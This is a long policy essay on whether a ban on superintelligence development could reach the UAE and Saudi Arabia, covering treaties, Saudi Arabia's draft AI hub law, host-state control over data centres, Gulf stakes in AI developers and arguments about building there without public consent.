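An American ban would leave the Emirati and Saudi governments largely free. Congress can punish American companies and cut off chips, but it cannot send officials to enforce a statute in Abu Dhabi without the UAE's permission. The Permanent Court of International Justice stated in a 1927 case about a collision at sea that a state may not use its power on another state's territory unless international law specifically allows it.

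State companies have less protection from American prosecution than governments do. In 2023 the US Supreme Court ruled that the American statute on foreign states' immunity did not shield Halkbank, a Turkish state bank, from criminal charges over Iran sanctions. G42 or Humain could therefore face charges over business connected with the United States. The Emirati armed forces, which can now import American chips without a licence, almost certainly could not be charged. A ban would bind the governments only if they agreed to it, most obviously through a treaty.

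### What a ruler can sign for his country

A treaty binds only the states that join it. The Saudi king can approve one by royal decree. In the UAE, the Federal Supreme Council ratifies treaties, and the constitution requires the government only to inform the Federal National Council of them and explain them. Lesser agreements need even less approval. At a 2026 session chaired by the crown prince, the Saudi cabinet authorised the interior minister to negotiate and sign civil defence memoranda with Oman and Belarus, Okaz reported.

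A ruler's signature would bind the country and his successors even if no resident had heard of the treaty. Democracies seldom hold referendums on treaties either, but their voters can remove the politicians who ratify them.

The UAE has already accepted a strict ban on a dangerous technology. In its 2009 nuclear agreement with the United States, it agreed not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel on its own territory, and to accept more intrusive international inspections. In return it got access to American nuclear technology. The agreement lets the UAE ask for new terms if Washington offers a better deal to another country in the Middle East. For years, Saudi Arabia resisted making the same promise. So an absolute monarchy can bind itself to a ban, but it will expect something in return and will compare its terms with those its neighbours get.

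The *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for public support before a prohibition is lifted, but not before one is imposed. Under its terms, a king could take his country into the ban without asking anyone. It would be harder to decide later whether the public had agreed to end it. If each government certified its own public's support, a ruler who wanted superintelligence could simply declare that his public agreed. He could also withdraw from the treaty as easily as he had joined. To make the public-support condition effective, a treaty would need to specify what counted as evidence and give the decision to somebody other than the ruler.

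### A draft treaty and the states outside it

Scher and colleagues summarise their draft treaty in a conference paper and give the full text in its appendix. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead the coalition and be the first members of its Executive Council. Other states with significant power over AI might join the council later, but Scher and colleagues want to keep it small so that it can change the rules quickly. The UAE and Saudi Arabia would probably start as ordinary members, bound by rules that the United States and China had written.

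The draft would limit training runs and ban those above 10²⁴ operations. Enforcing this would depend on knowing where the chips are, so nobody could keep more computing power than that of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. By Epoch AI's conversion, that equals about six of the GB300 chips intended for Stargate UAE. A single rack holds 72, more than eleven times the limit, so every serious AI data centre in the Gulf would need monitoring.

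At first, inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips could later replace some of the visits. They would also support separate checks by the United States and China, because neither trusts the other. Chinese inspections could be awkward in Abu Dhabi, where inspectors might want to visit a site beside an air base that hosts American troops. It would be even harder to let them into the underground facilities that Emirati officials are considering for military data.

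States outside the agreement would face export controls on AI chips and the machines that make them. If such a state worked towards superintelligence anyway, members could try diplomacy and sanctions, and then other ways to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work. Gulf governments know that such efforts can extend to military force, because Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025.

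Scher and colleagues expect such a coalition to attract nearly every country, partly by offering security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. This is quite plausible for the Gulf monarchies. If China were in the coalition, G42 could not turn to Huawei for chips either. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would close the largest gap in a purely American ban, even if Abu Dhabi refused to sign.

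The draft also restricts research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. After five years at that rate, a run of 10²⁴ operations could produce a model as capable as one that takes about 2.4 × 10²⁶ today. A small state outside the treaty could then use a modest cluster to train a model that now requires one of the largest clusters.

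To enforce the research rules, governments would have to find people with the relevant skills and check what they were working on. Scher and colleagues concede that a government could abuse this tracking, but they think the current course carries a much greater risk of authoritarian rule, because perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligent system. That is a strong reply when the alternative is an uncontrolled race, but it is less comforting to a Saudi computer scientist, whose government already imprisons people for posts on social media. Scher and colleagues suggest safeguards such as narrow powers and transparency, but these work best where courts and newspapers can hold officials to them.

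The paper opens by quoting the *Statement*, but its list of possible conditions for ending the ban leaves out public support. The list includes a long record of success in making AI systems safe, strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored development project. World leaders could add further conditions, such as ones on unemployment or concentrated power. As summarised there, the treaty would let governments lift the ban without consulting their public, whether or not the country is a democracy.

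### What the two governments have said about AI risk

By endorsing the Bletchley Declaration, issued at a British summit in November 2023, the UAE and Saudi Arabia accepted that the most capable AI models could cause serious or even catastrophic harm. The declaration calls for cooperation and research on safety, but not for a pause.

G42, an Emirati state company, and the Technology Innovation Institute, the government laboratory that makes the Falcon models, have gone further. In May 2024 they signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, along with OpenAI, xAI and others. The signatories promised to set a level at which risks would be intolerable, and not to develop a model at all if they could not keep its risks below that level. This conditional promise to stop resembles the *Statement*'s first condition, but it is voluntary, and each signatory sets its own limit and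 decides whether it has reached it. The commitments also don't require the public to agree.

Officials in both countries usually talk about AI as something to adopt quickly. The Emirati AI minister, Omar Al Olama, has warned against over-regulating it, citing the Ottoman Empire's ban on the printing press, which he blames for holding back the region. In March 2026 the Saudi cabinet named 2026 the "Year of Artificial Intelligence", according to DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia’s New Digital Economy* (2026). Saudi regulators have since issued a Responsible AI Policy, a national framework for managing AI risk and a draft "AI-First Policy".

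None of this shows how either ruler would respond to a treaty backed by Washington and Beijing. Al Olama's comparison suggests little sympathy for a ban, but the UAE was also keen on nuclear power when it gave up uranium enrichment.

### Data centres under foreign law

A host state can also agree to a data embassy, a data centre on its territory that operates under another country's law. Estonia, which had suffered large cyberattacks in 2007, agreed with Luxembourg in 2017 to set up the first one there, so that its government's essential records would survive a disaster at home. Monaco made a similar agreement with Luxembourg in 2021.

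The name is slightly misleading because ordinary diplomatic law does not cover these buildings. Each pair of states has to write its own rules, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Digital Embassies and AI Sovereignty* (2026). Bahrain took a different route and passed a law that lets foreign customers keep their data under their own country's law, for example Swiss law, as the World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026) describes. (Legal protection is no help against missiles, as Amazon's customers in Bahrain discovered.)

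Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law would extend the idea from backup copies to commercial AI. The communications regulator, CST (2025), intended one of the draft's three models for foreign governments and the other two for major AI and cloud companies. Each "hub" would be a whole data centre or a physically separate part of one. The table combines summaries from Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025) and CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* (2025).

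| | Private hub | Extended hub | Virtual hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who runs it** | A foreign government | An approved operator | A company incorporated in Saudi Arabia |
| **Whom it serves** | That government only | The operator or its customers | The company's customers |
| **Whose law governs** | The foreign government's | The law of the foreign country that signed the agreement | For customers' content, the law of the customer's own country |
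| **Treaty-style agreement with Saudi Arabia** | Required | Required | Not necessarily |

Saudi Arabia would give up the most control over private hubs. Its officials could enter one only for a critical threat such as a fire or a national emergency, according to Bird & Bird's *KSA* (2025). The kingdom would also promise to protect the hub's connections and resources.

Lawyers disagree about how far this protection applies to an extended hub. CMS found the wording unclear, while Al Tamimi & Company's *Saudi Arabia Unveils Draft AI Law* (2025) interprets the draft as applying the private-hub rules unless the parties agree otherwise. This matters because an extended hub is the most natural form for an American developer. The operator's business outside the hub would stay under Saudi law unless the kingdom granted an exemption.

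In a virtual hub, foreign courts could order the company to disclose or preserve a customer's data, and Saudi authorities would help to enforce their final orders. But Saudi Arabia could still step in if it reasonably thought that hosting or processing the data might be "a harmful act against the Kingdom or any other state", according to Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with ‘AI hub’ law*. The words "any other state" may matter because Saudi Arabia could use them to stop a customer from training a system that might endanger the whole world, without passing a ban of its own.

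The Council of Ministers could end any hub arrangement if diplomatic relations with the foreign country broke down, or "to protect the Kingdom's safety, national security, and sovereignty", as quoted in Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies*. The privileges would then continue for a while so that customers could move out. Pinsent Masons says this period would be at least 120 days for every kind of hub, but Al Tamimi & Company and Reed Smith say that minimum covers only some hubs, and that the agreement between the two states would set the period for the others. The latter reading makes more sense, because governments could negotiate their own terms.

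A 120-day grace period would leave time for a significant amount of training. On the earlier assumptions, xAI's planned first Saudi cluster of 18,000 chips could perform about 1.9 × 10²⁶ operations in that time. A termination clause meant to stop dangerous training would therefore need to end the training immediately and allow a grace period only for removing data.

The draft has not become law, as far as public information shows. The World Economic Forum still called it a draft in May 2026. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* describes it as not in force and notes that, despite its title, it does not regulate AI systems. The law would take effect 60 days after official publication. For now, Saudi law applies throughout Humain's data centres.

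### Whose ban would apply inside a hub

Suppose Saudi Arabia enacted the draft as written, the United States banned training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and the kingdom had no ban of its own.

| Site and user | Ban that would apply inside |
|---|---|
| xAI in an extended hub under American law | The American ban, with Saudi consent |
| A foreign developer in a virtual hub, from a country without a ban | None from its own country |
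| Humain in an ordinary Saudi data centre | None from Saudi Arabia |

American export rules could still restrict the chips in all three cases.

An extended hub would make an American ban easier to enforce. The ban would bind xAI anyway, but American investigators now need Saudi cooperation to do anything at a Saudi site. An agreement setting up the hub could give them access in advance. The draft would also require the foreign government to guarantee that the operator obeyed its laws, so the United States would have promised Saudi Arabia that it would supervise xAI.

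A virtual hub could let a developer avoid a Saudi ban. The law of the customer's country of incorporation would apply, so the developer could set up a company in a country without a ban and rent Saudi chips through it. Saudi Arabia would have to approve that country's legal system for use in hubs, so it could prevent this by approving only countries with an equivalent ban.

If instead Saudi Arabia banned large training runs and the United States did not, the Saudi ban might not apply inside an American hub. Saudi Arabia could end the arrangement on grounds of national security, but that would be much clumsier than enforcing a law. A sensible treaty would require members to apply the ban inside every data embassy they host, whichever country's law governs the data.

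The draft law also had a commercial purpose. Before Nvidia announced its first chip sale to Humain in May 2025, political analysts and people in the industry told Computer Weekly that embassy status could help Saudi Arabia get AI chips that American rules then kept out. Washington has since approved sales without that status, which may be one reason the law has made so little visible progress.

### What the host can do with the site

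Whatever a contract or treaty provided, the host state's police and power company would be the ones on the spot. The host could take four kinds of action:

| Action | What it would achieve | Main cost to the host |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the power | Stops every job almost at once | Also stops local services running there |
| Seize the site | Gives it the chips and perhaps the models | Loses foreign staff, spare parts and new chips |
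| Demand access | Could reveal who is using the chips and for what | Drives tenants away |
| Refuse inspectors | Hides what the chips are doing | Makes other states suspect a violation |

Cutting the power is the simplest way to enforce a ban, because officials would not need to understand the model, get past its encryption or persuade the developer to cooperate. If Abu Dhabi joined a treaty and caught a tenant violating it, the government could stop the computation in minutes, much faster than an American court could. Control over the electricity would also let the government threaten tenants for reasons unrelated to safety.

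State companies are already building or holding many of the sites, so seizure would be less dramatic than it sounds. Saudi Arabia has also used a gentler method, gradually buying out the American owners of Aramco between 1973 and 1980. Aramco now holds 49% of Humain. A government that took over an AI data centre would get the buildings and chips, but it would get a usable copy of the tenant's model only if it could defeat the encryption or had help from someone with the keys.

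The UAE has already claimed a right to supervise these sites closely. Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, the government's head of cyber security, said in November 2026 that data centres must be secured as "sovereign assets from the first design drawing". He wanted that protection to cover every supplier with remote access, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE’s AI build-out depends on a united approach* (2026). This advice is reasonable after a year of drone strikes, but it would also justify checking or blocking the connections that an American developer or chip supplier might use to monitor a training run.

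The host would still need foreign help to keep a frontier site useful. Humain, AMD and Cisco promote their joint systems as a way to strengthen Saudi Arabia's AI sovereignty, The National reported, although the two American companies supply the processors and networking equipment. The Tony Blair Institute warns governments that put their data abroad that software updates, subcontractors and outside control systems can all give others leverage over them. The warning applies equally to a host that buys its equipment abroad.

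Large training runs are particularly hard to keep going without skilled staff and spare parts. When Meta trained its biggest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 Nvidia chips, unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, or roughly once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a run on the 35,000 chips that Washington approved for G42 in 2025 would stop about every hour and a half. Meta's engineers could usually restart training quickly, but a team that had lost its suppliers would find this harder each month as spare chips ran out.

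A Gulf government that seized a site could probably finish one large training run before the equipment deteriorated much. Chips keep working when their maker stops sending updates, and a developer can start training from an existing open-weight model. G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute employ engineers who have trained large models.

In normal times, the host can stop the work fairly easily by cutting the power, as can the developer by withdrawing its model and staff. Continuing without the other is much harder, though not impossible. A joint ban would therefore be easier to enforce than one against a country that designed and built its own chips, provided it takes effect before the host has stockpiled enough chips to manage alone.

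### The state as shareholder

The Gulf states also own parts of the companies that a ban would restrict. Abu Dhabi's main vehicle is MGX, an AI investment company that Mubadala and G42 founded in 2024. Sheikh Tahnoon chairs it. These are the best-known investments:

- **OpenAI:** MGX joined a funding round in October 2024 and bought shares from current and former employees a year later. It was also one of the first investors in Stargate, OpenAI's American data-centre venture.
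- **xAI:** MGX invested in December 2024, as did Kingdom Holding, a Saudi company in which the Public Investment Fund has a minority stake. Humain put in $3 billion in early 2026, just before Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought xAI, and so became a SpaceX shareholder.
- **Anthropic:** A company owned by Mubadala bought about $500 million of shares in 2024 from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Anthropic had reportedly ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds. MGX was one of the lead investors in its $30 billion funding round of February 2026.

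The exact size of most of these holdings is not public, but they are small minority stakes. SpaceX and xAI had a reported combined value of $1.25 trillion, so $3 billion would buy about a quarter of one per cent. Joining the OpenAI financing round that Lee reported would add to these holdings.

A ban on developers would not normally reach these shareholders. Owning shares in OpenAI does not make MGX a developer. If OpenAI broke the law, OpenAI would pay the fine, and MGX would lose only if its shares fell in value. The law could go further and prohibit anyone from knowingly financing a banned training run. An American rule in force since January 2025 offers a precedent, as it stops American investors from funding certain Chinese companies developing AI models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

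A similar financing rule could stop MGX from paying for banned work at OpenAI, because OpenAI would break American law by taking the money. The rule would have much less effect on Emirati money going to an Emirati company. If an American ban made OpenAI less attractive, Abu Dhabi could invest more in G42 or try to hire American researchers for a new laboratory in the Emirates, and only a treaty or the chip rules would then hinder it.

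The investments also give the rulers a financial reason to oppose a ban. As national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoon would probably have a major part in deciding whether the UAE joined a treaty and in enforcing it. He also controls G42 and chairs a fund with shares in three of the leading developers. In Saudi Arabia, the crown prince would decide on a ban, and he chairs Humain. American politicians can own technology shares too, but they have to disclose them and face voters who may object.

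That conflict of interest could be weaker than it looks. OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic already earn money from existing models, and a ban limited to superintelligence would let them continue. A fund that owned shares in all three might even prefer a ban that applied equally to every developer, since each could spend less on racing the others. Whether Abu Dhabi agrees depends on how much of its investment was for existing products and how much was for the chance to own part of a superintelligence.

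## Whether to build in the Gulf before the public has agreed

The companies are building without waiting for a ban or for anyone to measure public support. Most arguments over whether they should build are about China, power and money, and few mention the public.

### Build now, or China will

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration argued that the United States should export its AI technology to friendly countries. Failing to meet their demand, it said, would be "an unforced error" that sent them to America's rivals. OpenAI's version sounds more idealistic. OpenAI (2025) offers governments "democratic AI rails" as "a clear alternative to authoritarian versions of AI". Its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, said the world would have to choose between democratic and autocratic AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025). Together they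 make this argument:

1. The Gulf states will get advanced AI whatever the United States does.
2. If American companies do not supply it, Chinese companies will.
3. American systems in the Gulf are better than Chinese ones.
4. Therefore, American companies should build there now.

**Premise 1** is true of ordinary AI, because anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on a modest number of chips. The premise is doubtful for a gigawatt cluster, which needs hundreds of thousands of chips that Washington can withhold. A defender could reply that rich states can buy computing elsewhere. France and the UAE, for example, are pursuing a data-centre venture worth more than $30 billion with money from MGX, the Abu Dhabi investment company, though that site would probably need American chips too.

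**Premise 2** is weaker still. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, estimates that China made only 1–4% as many AI chips as the United States in 2025 and will make 1–2% as many in 2026. Supplying the Gulf with even 2% of American output would therefore take all of China's 2026 production. Chinese developers want those chips themselves, and China has enough land and power to run them all.

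China could still sell a few thousand chips at a loss to win influence, which would be plenty for government chatbots. It may also catch up: Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, thinks China is several years behind in producing frontier chips in quantity but expects it to make its own eventually. So the premise holds for small systems now and might hold for large ones later, but it does not explain why anyone had to start a 1 GW cluster in 2025.

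**Premise 3** depends on what makes an AI system democratic. OpenAI's definition includes letting people choose how they use AI, ensuring free competition, and preventing governments from using AI "to amass control". Sherwood News contrasted this language with the two monarchies' history of human rights violations.

OpenAI replies that it keeps control. In its security principles for the programme, it promises to approve everyone who gets access to its models, to assess risks before each new deployment, and to keep the world's most advanced AI infrastructure in America. It also accepts that some models may be too risky for some locations. These are sensible protections against theft, but they do less to prevent misuse by a government that is a paying customer. OpenAI's usage rules forbid some kinds of surveillance, but outsiders cannot check how it applies them in Abu Dhabi.

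If all three premises were true, they would justify supplying the Gulf with existing models, but they would not show that anyone there or elsewhere had agreed to superintelligence. OpenAI says it is "excited to collaborate on future directions for global democratic input", but it has not made building conditional on that input.

Competition with China may not have been OpenAI's original reason for going to Abu Dhabi. Rod Solaimani, its regional policy lead, told WAM (2026) that talks with Emirati officials began in 2023 and were about whether there would be enough chips and energy, and which countries had the vision to use AI for their people. In WAM's report, he doesn't mention China or any attempt to find out what those people wanted.

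### The case against very large sites

Amodei made the opposite case in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. He ranks who might misuse powerful AI to seize or hold power, putting the Chinese Communist Party first and democracies that are competitive in AI second. "Non-democratic countries with large datacenters" come third, ahead of AI companies such as his own. He does not name the UAE or Saudi Arabia, but they fit the description better than almost any other country.

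He worries that such a government could take over a site and use the AI running there for its own ends. The argument against building needs two more premises to become an argument about public support.

| Premise | Objection | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| A very large site gives its host government power over advanced AI | The developer controls the models and can withdraw them | The host controls the land and the electricity, and might seize the site with the models still on it |
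| An unelected ruler could use that power without being removed | Elected governments can abuse AI too, and Amodei ranks them as the greater worry | Courts and voters can still restrain an elected government, although he thinks some of those safeguards are eroding |
| The public has not agreed to the development of superintelligence | No public has agreed to it anywhere, so this would also rule out sites in Texas | True, but Texans can campaign against a site and vote out the officials who approved it |

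Amodei accepts roughly the first two premises but not the third. He objects to the power a site could give an autocrat, and would presumably still object if a perfect poll found that every Emirati was in favour. In the same essay he calls stopping AI development, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". Supporters of the *Statement on Superintelligence* can therefore cite his warning about autocrats, but they can't cite him in support of a ban.

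He also qualifies the warning in a footnote, accepting that data centres in such countries could help democracies compete with China, particularly if companies from democracies control them. He says they pose little risk "unless they are very large", but on balance thinks "caution is warranted".

Amodei gives no figure for "very large". Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe a 100 MW data centre as large but no longer big enough for frontier training. If the threshold is roughly 100 MW, Humain's 84 MW expansion with Nvidia falls below it, while the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE is above it. The threshold would have to change as chips improved.

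Amodei's later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, does not exclude monarchies. He wants democracies to form a coalition that shares chips among its members and denies them to adversaries, and he rejects treating AI as a product to "diffuse" around the world for the sake of trade. Countries that are "less naturally aligned" could join later if they met the coalition's standards, which include rejecting AI-powered repression. A king could in principle agree to those standards without holding an election, so they would not amount to public consent either.

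Phillips-Robins and colleagues want the United States to work with Gulf governments but not to rely on them too heavily, citing close ties to China, the region's wars and "a desire to use AI for surveillance and social control". They also argue that autocracies are more likely to cause an AI catastrophe, because officials who fear punishment hide bad news, as they did before the Chernobyl disaster.

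That last point applies to the scientific condition as well as the public one. If engineers at a Gulf site were afraid to report a dangerous failure, scientists elsewhere might agree that a system was safe without knowing about the failure. An American developer's staff could report such a failure through their company, so the danger is greater at sites that a state company runs alone.

Critics in Congress have mostly raised concerns other than public consent. In May 2025 John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on competition with China, warned that Beijing could use the Gulf deals to gain access to American chips, and called for safeguards before any more agreements. The data-centre moratorium bill is an exception, as it includes a clause on local approval.

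### Anthropic and Gulf money

Anthropic's own fundraising complicates Amodei's position. In a July 2025 memo obtained by WIRED, he told staff that the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar, although this would enrich "dictators", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*. He wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. He added that he wished the company were not in this position, The American Bazaar reported.

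In his memo, Dario Amodei distinguished between taking Gulf money and building large data centres in the Gulf, which he still thought dangerous. But he conceded that the prospect of further investment could give the Gulf funds some influence over Anthropic. He proposed taking whatever money the company could get without other commitments, and refusing if the investors asked for any.

Anthropic then took a good deal of it:

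| Date | Gulf investors | Occasion |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) | $13 billion round |
| February 2026 | MGX as a co-leader, and QIA | $30 billion round |
| May 2026 | MGX and QIA | $65 billion round |
| November 2026 | MGX | Stock market listing |

The first of these opened Anthropic to a source of capital it had previously ignored, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar's $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025). By May, QIA (2026) had announced its third consecutive investment, and Anthropic listed MGX among the round's significant investors.

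MGX had an unrealised gain of about $20 billion after Anthropic's first day of trading, a spokesperson for the fund told The National (*Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO*, 2026). The gain was about two-thirds of the estimated cost of the whole Stargate UAE cluster, but the shares fell roughly 8.5% the next day.

Biddle (2026), in *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, asks how a company can campaign against repressive governments' use of AI while one of those governments owns part of the company. The criticism has some merit, because Anthropic's success now enriches a government whose power over AI Amodei wants to limit, and that government can spend its profits on data centres.

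Still, a shareholder with a small stake cannot seize a model or see what it is computing, while a host country might do both. As far as public announcements show, Anthropic has not built a large site in the Gulf, so Amodei has kept to the distinction in his memo. His argument about data centres would be just as sound if he had not. Since the listing, Anthropic also has much less choice about who owns its shares, because MGX can buy more on the open market.

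### Leaving it to the American public

Some defenders of the Gulf sites would say the host's form of government hardly matters. OpenAI is an American company and stresses that it developed the Stargate UAE agreement "in close coordination with the U.S. government". On this view, the company answers to elected officials, who answer to American voters, so voters have some democratic control over the site even though Emiratis have none.

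The first of the argument's three steps is that the developer, not the host, decides what happens at the site. This is partly right. Phillips-Robins and colleagues agree that a country does not automatically control the models that foreign companies train on its soil. But they expect hosts to have "a substantial say" over safety tests and permitted uses, because it is easier to put pressure on a company that has already spent money on buildings. If "infrastructure is destiny", as OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said of the programme according to Fortune (2025), it matters a great deal who controls the infrastructure.

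Next, the US government has to decide on the American public's behalf. Officials approved the chips, but Congress never voted on the Gulf agreements, and the July 2026 rule favouring the UAE took effect without public comment. Defenders can fairly reply that presidents conduct much of foreign policy this way, and that Congress could have stopped them.

Finally, voters have to be able to judge the decision, and here the record is poor. On 1 May 2025, two weeks before the campus agreement, World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company part-owned by the Trump family, announced that MGX would use World Liberty's digital dollar for a $2 billion investment in the crypto exchange Binance. World Liberty earns interest on the dollars that back the currency, so at a 4% annual rate it would earn $80 million for each year the holder kept the $2 billion.

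In September 2025 the New York Times examined the two deals together. It reported that Steve Witkoff, Trump's Middle East envoy, had argued for giving the Emiratis access to the chips while his son Zach was running World Liberty. The newspaper found no evidence that either side had explicitly offered one deal in return for the other. The White House denied any conflict of interest.

In January 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that a company backed by Sheikh Tahnoon had agreed, four days before Trump's inauguration, to buy 49% of World Liberty for $500 million. Neither side had announced the purchase. Because Sheikh Tahnoon controlled G42, he had a direct interest in the chips. World Liberty said that neither Trump nor Steve Witkoff was involved in the transaction, and that the deal gave the buyer no influence over policy. Trump said he did not know about the investment and that his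 sons were handling the business. Senator Elizabeth Warren called the deal corruption and demanded that the administration reverse the chip sales.

None of this proves that a bribe secured the chip sales. The administration had a policy reason for them, and Microsoft had already invested in G42 under President Biden. But the argument from American accountability fails even without proof of a bribe, because for a year Americans who wanted to judge the decision did not know that the Emirati official who gained most from it had a large financial tie to the president's family.

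Better disclosure would fix only this last step. It would not show that Americans support building superintelligence, or give them the right to accept the risk for everyone else.

### Whether a ban would move the work to monarchies

Amodei's January essay makes a well-known objection to any ban. If all the companies in democratic countries stopped or slowed down, he wrote, "then authoritarian countries would simply keep going". Applied to the Gulf, the argument is that a ban binding only democracies would send development to Abu Dhabi and Riyadh, where the public has even less control over it. This assumes that a ban could not reach the Gulf, that developers there could carry on without American help, and that the result would be worse than no ban.

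The first assumption is false if the ban covers both American companies' foreign subsidiaries and American chips, but it would be true if a careless law left out either one.

The second assumption depends on what a Gulf company could do by itself.

| | Makes relocation easier | Makes relocation harder |
|---|---|---|
| **Chips** | G42 and Humain have approval for 35,000 GB300s each, and the Emirati government can import more without a licence | New supplies need American cooperation, and China makes too few to replace them |
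| **Staff** | State companies can offer very high salaries and have trained models of their own | Neither country has produced a frontier model, and the war may make it harder to recruit engineers |
| **Ownership** | State companies own many of the sites, and MGX raised $49 billion for its AI fund in July 2026 | MGX plans to put up to 80% of its portfolio into American projects, which Washington could threaten |
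| **Electricity** | Officials can direct state utilities to serve data centres first | The region generates far too little to host the whole industry |

Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that AI data centres will use more than 100 GW worldwide by 2030. Running 100 GW for a year takes 876 terawatt-hours. The Gulf countries together generated just over 800 terawatt-hours in 2023, so they could not host the whole industry even if all of that electricity went to data centres.

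Relocation could still do harm, because one dangerous training run needs only a tiny fraction of the industry's electricity. The shortage of chips and experienced researchers is a better reason to think a Gulf developer would be slow. Almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing was in the United States in May 2025. But Abu Dhabi could try to hire researchers the ban had put out of work.

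Amodei was thinking mainly of China when he wrote that authoritarian countries would keep going. He treats most other non-democratic countries differently, because they have no companies producing frontier models and because running AI on a large scale does not give them "the ability to push the frontier". Research agents could weaken that distinction, since running enough of them may push the frontier. For now, however, his essay offers little support for the idea that the Gulf would carry on alone.

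On the third assumption, a defender of the ban can use part of Amodei's argument against him. He says there is no meaningful way to enforce a halt on autocracies, but he also proposes denying them chips and chip-making equipment. He thinks this would delay them by a few years, and he wants democracies to use that time to build AI more carefully. They could use it to pause instead. Amodei would reply that democracies must still be ahead when the delay ends. That is a serious objection in the case of China, which is why an agreement with Beijing matters so much, but a monarchy that depends on American chips is much less of a threat.

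A ban combined with a chip rule would therefore probably reduce development in the Gulf. Relocation is a bigger danger when a country restricts data centres but not exports, as Together AI's expansion in Saudi Arabia suggests.

### Speed and local opposition

Gulf governments advertise how quickly they make decisions. *How the Gulf is shaping the future of artificial intelligence*, a promotional article in Gulf News from November 2026, lists "fast decision-making" among the region's natural advantages. Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe the same advantage more critically, writing that governments there can override political opposition and that regulatory processes are "swift or nonexistent".

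Local opposition has delayed data centre projects in the United States. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, counted $98 billion worth of projects that opponents had blocked or delayed between late March and June 2025. That August the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a large scheme called Project Blue, but the developers kept trying to build it outside the city limits. Legislators in Virginia, Georgia and Oklahoma have since proposed bills to block new data centres.

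Yet the Gulf's lead in building is small. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate how long a large data centre takes from approval to its first running chips:

| Country | Typical time |
|---|---|
| UAE | About 22 months |
| United States | 24 months |
| United Kingdom | 34 months |
| South Korea | 40 months |
| Germany | 42 months |

The Emirati figure does not account for the war, and it combines finished projects with announced ones, some of which may be late. If Khazna meets its current target, the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE will have taken just over 19 months from its announcement. By Phillips-Robins and colleagues' count, OpenAI got the first 147 MW of its site in Abilene, Texas, running in 13 months. The start dates may not be exactly comparable, but Abu Dhabi was clearly not faster.

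These estimates exclude early planning and land permits, the stage when neighbours are most likely to object. They therefore leave out much of the delay that opposition causes American developers, as well as the projects it stops altogether. The UAE's advantage is probably larger than two months for a developer who has not yet found a site, but it may be very small for one who chooses a Texas county that welcomes the project.

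Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculate that a year's delay costs a 100 MW American data centre about $550 million, or 5.5% of its lifetime value. Residents who can credibly threaten such a delay can bargain for lower electricity bills, a quieter cooling system or a different site. When a Gulf government promises that nobody will hold up construction, it is also promising that residents won't have this bargaining power.

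Speed could still be a sign of consent if people were free to object and chose not to. Suppose the residents near a new site are equally likely to support or oppose the project. In an American county, it might go ahead without delay 80% of the time if residents supported it and 40% of the time if they opposed it. The lack of delay would then raise the probability of support from 50% to about 67%. In Abu Dhabi, the figures might be 95% and 90%, because the state would build the project either way, and the lack of delay would raise the probability of support to only about 51%.

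Those numbers are invented, and the American evidence is weaker than they suggest, because developers look for places where opponents have little power. Some delays in the Gulf also have nothing to do with residents. EnterpriseAM reported that parts shortages and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz have held up work there. The speed of a project in Abu Dhabi is poor evidence of whether residents support or oppose it.

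American protests are also imperfect evidence of what people think about superintelligence. Amodei sees hostility to data centres largely as an outlet for wider economic worries about AI. If he is right, people who object to a data centre at a council meeting in Arizona may be worried about jobs as well as noise and water. Emiratis and Saudis may or may not share these fears, but their governments give them no comparable place to express them. Fast construction in the Gulf would be better evidence of consent if residents of either country had managed to stop a large AI project.
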